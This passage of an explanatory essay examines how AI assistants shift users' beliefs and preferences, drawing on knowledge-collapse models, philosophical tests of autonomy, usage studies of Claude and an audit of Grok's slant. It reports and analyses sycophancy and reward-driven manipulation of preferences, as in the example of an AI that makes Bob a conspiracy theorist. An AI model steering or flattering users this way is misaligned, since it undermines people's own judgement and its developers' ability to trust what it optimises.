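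The results are mixed too. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials, or outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers.

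The speed of retraining may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people learn from each other and from an AI trained on their current beliefs. If the AI updates slowly, its designers can weight different people's beliefs in a way that improves what society learns under a wide range of conditions. Above a certain speed, no such weighting exists, because the AI mostly learns from beliefs it has just influenced. In the model, society learns more with several specialised AIs, each trained on people who know about one topic, than with no AI. Replacing them with a single general AI worsens learning on at least one topic.

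### When people stop finding things out

A feedback loop can also form when people rely on AI instead of learning for themselves. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), people need general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much risk they can bear. Studying provides both, and some of the general knowledge spreads to everyone. If an AI agent tells people what suits their situation, they have less reason to study. Each person may make better decisions today, but the community produces less general knowledge for the next generation, which makes studying even less useful.

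General knowledge also goes out of date in this model, so the community has to keep replacing it. Whether the community can keep up depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for it. When little knowledge is left, and a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than about 4%, the remaining knowledge dwindles to nothing. The AI's advice then becomes useless too, because people can't apply it without general knowledge. If the AI is accurate enough, this collapse happens no matter how much the community knew at the start. Better ways of pooling what people know always make collapse less likely.

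The agent gives each person different advice, so this isn't a theory of conformity. It matters here because people who still find things out for themselves are a source of independent views, which could weaken the other loops. B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026), a Danish news report about the study by Wright and colleagues, uses "knowledge collapse" more loosely, for what may follow if chatbots show people fewer nuances and a narrower selection of sources.

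The best evidence for the theory is that people now share less on public websites. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% fall in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, the programming site. This fall doesn't show that programmers know less, because they may be asking a chatbot the routine questions they used to post. The same critique objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge. This assumption looks doubtful, since Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of the model where AI produces some general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge can still shrink but no longer falls to zero.

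Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the main results would change if the people in the model differed from one another and its generations overlapped. These gaps matter because the proposed remedy is drastic. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, it would start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, then permanently cap their accuracy. The theory is a weak basis for deliberately making advice worse, because its central quantity hasn't been measured.

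### What would stop a loop

Stubbornness is the simplest limit on this feedback. In the network model, giving half the weight to their innate opinion is enough for people to dampen the AI's bias. Real people are probably more stubborn about questions they have thought about for years than about a new law or an unfamiliar product.

Information from outside the loop helps only if people give it enough weight. In the lock-in model, users never stop making accurate measurements, but above the threshold they still end up wrong. They would do better if they knew that the AI was partly repeating their own views and gave its answer less weight for that reason. The AI can also add information of its own. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors even though it was sycophantic, so feedback is less likely to make people's beliefs increasingly false on questions with checkable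 answers.

Competing models can limit the shift in average opinion if their biases differ. In the network example, suppose that a random half of people used an AI with ν = 0.7 and the others used one with ν = 0.2. The two biases would cancel out, and average opinion would stay at 0.45. If the second AI had ν = 0.6, average opinion would still rise by 0.06, compared with 0.08 if everyone used the first AI. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar biases although they came from different companies, so more companies may not provide much protection.

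Tastes are harder to protect with outside information, because no measurement can show that someone is wrong to prefer a fashionable greeting or a popular film. The main limit on the feedback is therefore people's own preferences, which only partly offset the chatbot's influence in the earlier greeting example.

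## When does a changed preference remain a person's own?

A preference can be a person's own even if someone else influenced it. Parents, friends, teachers and books influence nearly everything people like and believe, and people are often grateful for it. Measuring how far AI shifts opinions is therefore not enough to determine whether the shift is objectionable. That also depends on how the shift happened and whether the person can still change their mind.

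Suppose Ruth opposes nuclear power in January. She discusses the news with an AI assistant most evenings, and by June she wants the government to build new reactors. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for whether her new view is her own.

### Endorsement on reflection

One test is whether Ruth endorses her new view when she thinks it over. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a version that judges the whole period by her preferences at the end. If she is glad in June that she had the conversations, her new view passes.

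A person may judge an assistant by preferences that the assistant helped to form. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and endorses the result, although it might have horrified her at the start.

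Asking the earlier Ruth isn't much better. In January she would have rejected the view she holds in June, but people reject many views before they hear the evidence for them. A stricter test is whether she would still endorse her view if she knew exactly how she came to hold it.

### Hidden steering

Ruth would have reason to feel cheated if the company behind the assistant had secretly instructed it to promote nuclear power. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) distinguishes agency, the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, which requires that a person's priorities come from herself. An assistant can increase a person's agency while reducing her autonomy.

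Koralus compares this with *nudges*, which influence people's choices without removing any options. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. He fears that AI systems that frame most of people's choices would become an "autocomplete for life". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends nudges, argues that they are inevitable because every choice comes in some frame. Koralus replies that many old cities have a layout that nobody planned, so a frame can exist without anyone designing it to influence people. He adds that framing often makes little difference to what people choose. But if framing rarely matters, an AI can't steer people far with it, which weakens Koralus's own worry. The AI would have to use other means, such as choosing which arguments people see.

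The assistant might also favour nuclear power because of its training data, without anyone intending it. Nobody would have deceived Ruth, but the effect on her would be the same. Telling her about the slant might not help, since warnings didn't protect people from the influence of biased writing assistants. This test is therefore better at showing whether a company treated Ruth fairly than whether her view is her own.

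### Room to explore alternatives

Ruth's view is more clearly her own if she could easily have reached a different one. Kanwal and Tran propose that the less certain an AI system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's future options open. Koralus wants AI to ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave the conclusion to the user. Ruth passes this test if the assistant showed her the best arguments against nuclear power and she could still change her mind.

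The test can detect a problem even when nobody has deceived Ruth and she is happy with the result. But it can also be too strict, because people deliberately close off alternatives when they join a religious order or have children. Exploring alternatives also takes time, and Koralus himself worries that people who face too many complex choices will lose the ability to act effectively.

### Adaptive preferences

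In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined *adaptive preferences*, which people unknowingly adjust to what they think they can get. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose Ruth originally wanted the country to run entirely on wind and solar power. The assistant never argued against this, but it treated the idea as unrealistic and compared only two options, gas and nuclear power. As Ruth stopped expecting a country run on wind and solar, she gradually stopped wanting it. She might sincerely endorse her new view, even though she holds it partly because the assistant lowered her expectations.

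Elster suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by seeing what happens when the missing option becomes available. If Ruth finds out that wind and solar power could be enough and returns to her old view, her support for nuclear power was probably adaptive. If she has learned something about reactors that she finds convincing in itself, she will probably keep her new view.

The same test works for tastes. Someone whose agent has chosen only thrillers for months could browse the full catalogue for a few weeks and see whether they still prefer thrillers. In an experiment on Spotify, the effects of two weeks of personalised podcast suggestions shrank quickly after the experiment ended, which suggests that much of the change depended on what the app was offering.

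Adaptation isn't always bad. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has adapted to her circumstances, and it would be odd to tell her she doesn't really love it. Ruth's case is more troubling because the limit on her options came from the assistant's answers and may not have been real.

### Why satisfying preferences is not enough

"Give people what they prefer" stops being a neutral standard for an AI system if the system can change what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues show this with a model in which an AI takes a series of actions, each of which can change a person's preferences as well as the world.

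In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he rates that step at −100 but becomes a believer. He then rates every later step with such content at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 at each step. Over ten steps, an AI that keeps showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + (9 × 100) = 800. So an AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each step, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

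The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to start believing them, while the converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop. We can't tell from the numbers which of them is right, because the same numbers can also describe welcome influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the AI looks like a good teacher.

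Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards that a developer could use, and found problems with all of them:

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards winning them over by any means |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
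| Those the person would have developed without AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| The person's at each moment, if AI leaves their development unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One "correct" set | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

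The third problem affects Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Recommender systems that maximise engagement come closest to the first standard. Preference tuning resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues proposed the last standard because it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as, perhaps, good teaching.

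Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and assume that the developer knows exactly how preferences change. Real developers know much less, which makes the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

Kanwal and Tran object that under the last standard an AI should often do nothing, and that it can't avoid influencing people anyway. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. These include reflective endorsement, open options, and reasonable harmony between people's immediate wants and their goals, identity and values. The AI also shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.

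Another limit caps how far the AI may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, such as what they would have been without it. Suppose Ruth's support for nuclear power would have stayed at 3 out of 10 without the AI and is 5 with it, a distance of 2. The formula adds this distance at every step, so after 20 weekly steps the total is 40. A lasting change will therefore eventually exceed any fixed cap, even if Ruth has only learned something true.

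The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor, and they concede that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set limits, so their proposal is more a research agenda than a set of rules developers could apply now.

### How often people hand over value judgements

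The best field evidence on this comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Among other things, it rated how far users left value judgements to the AI. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

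| Level | What users do | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally ask for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly ask for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leave moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, these make up about 2% of conversations. The severe level is rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones.

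In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether someone in their life was treating them badly. Claude often gave a firm verdict, such as calling a partner "toxic", and users rarely objected. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these judgements, so Claude was mostly going along with users rather than pushing them.

Sharma and colleagues also rated the risk that conversations would distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle posed at least a moderate risk of one or more of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

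These figures measure the risk of harm, not actual harm. Patients often defer to doctors without losing their own values, and the study has no figures on how often people ask friends for the same verdicts. In the main sample, the researchers found no case where a user's value judgements had demonstrably moved away from their own values. But they could detect such a change only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would probably see nothing wrong.

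A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations shows why endorsement is an unreliable test. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were less positive than average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, though this is partly circular because the researchers treated regret as a sign of such cases. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

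Risky conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The classifications are also rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. And the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow someone like Ruth over several months.

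### Who sets the direction

When a system influences millions of people, it matters who decides which views it favours. On the social network X, users can press "Explain this post" to get background from Grok, the platform's AI model. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled how AI-edited posts spread through a network and also tested whether Grok's explanations favour one side on abortion.

They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, using the feature's published instructions. Each answer contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. A GPT model then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

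For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported them and 4% opposed them. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

The instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed one at a time. One told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for bold and unconcerned with what others think.) This guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the slant was no longer statistically significant. It doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended this effect.

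The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, an AI classified the claims, and nobody measured whether the explanations changed readers' minds. But the audit shows how easily a platform can change the slant of its AI, perhaps by accident. It also complicates the test of hidden steering, because anyone could look up the instructions but very few people who press the button will.

### What developers promise

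In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which contains the rules for its models, around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

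Being faithful to a user's present intent can conflict with supporting their agency. The new Spec also explains how models should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what a user wants. If Ruth's assistant does this in June, it will conclude that she supports nuclear power, a view it helped her form. Being faithful to her present intent could mean confirming its own earlier influence, while supporting her agency could mean reminding her what she used to think and why.

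In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec.

Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, is more explicit about independent thinking. The January 2026 version tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all could have an outsized effect on society. It also treats influence that people would be upset to discover as a warning sign of manipulation, which is close to the test of hidden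 steering. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from December 2025, so their results don't show whether this version changed how often Claude gives moral verdicts.

### What European law allows

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's two main laws in this area leave such influence mostly lawful. One of these laws, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, although they describe it as not yet in force. Its rules apply in stages, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

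Those developers must document how they trained and tested their models, but it is unclear whether they must test for political slant. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these would include a slant in edited posts. Stricter rules cover AI intended to influence elections, but a button that explains posts has no such stated purpose.

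The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove about a slightly one-sided explanation.

The other law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections. This duty seems broad enough to cover a platform-wide slant, even if every claim is true. But nobody has shown that such a slant changes real opinions or votes. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count it as a systemic risk, or that the EU will enforce the law effectively. The European Commission did fine X €120 million under the act in December 2025, but for other breaches, such as misleading blue ticks.

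A law against slanted AI would require someone to define a neutral position on abortion, and would hold AI to a stricter standard than newspapers, which may lawfully take sides. A narrower rule could require platforms to publish the instructions they give their AI systems. Tsirtsis and colleagues were able to trace Grok's slant to one line of its instructions because those instructions were public. Publishing them wouldn't reveal a slant that comes from training, though, so outsiders would also need to test the systems' answers.
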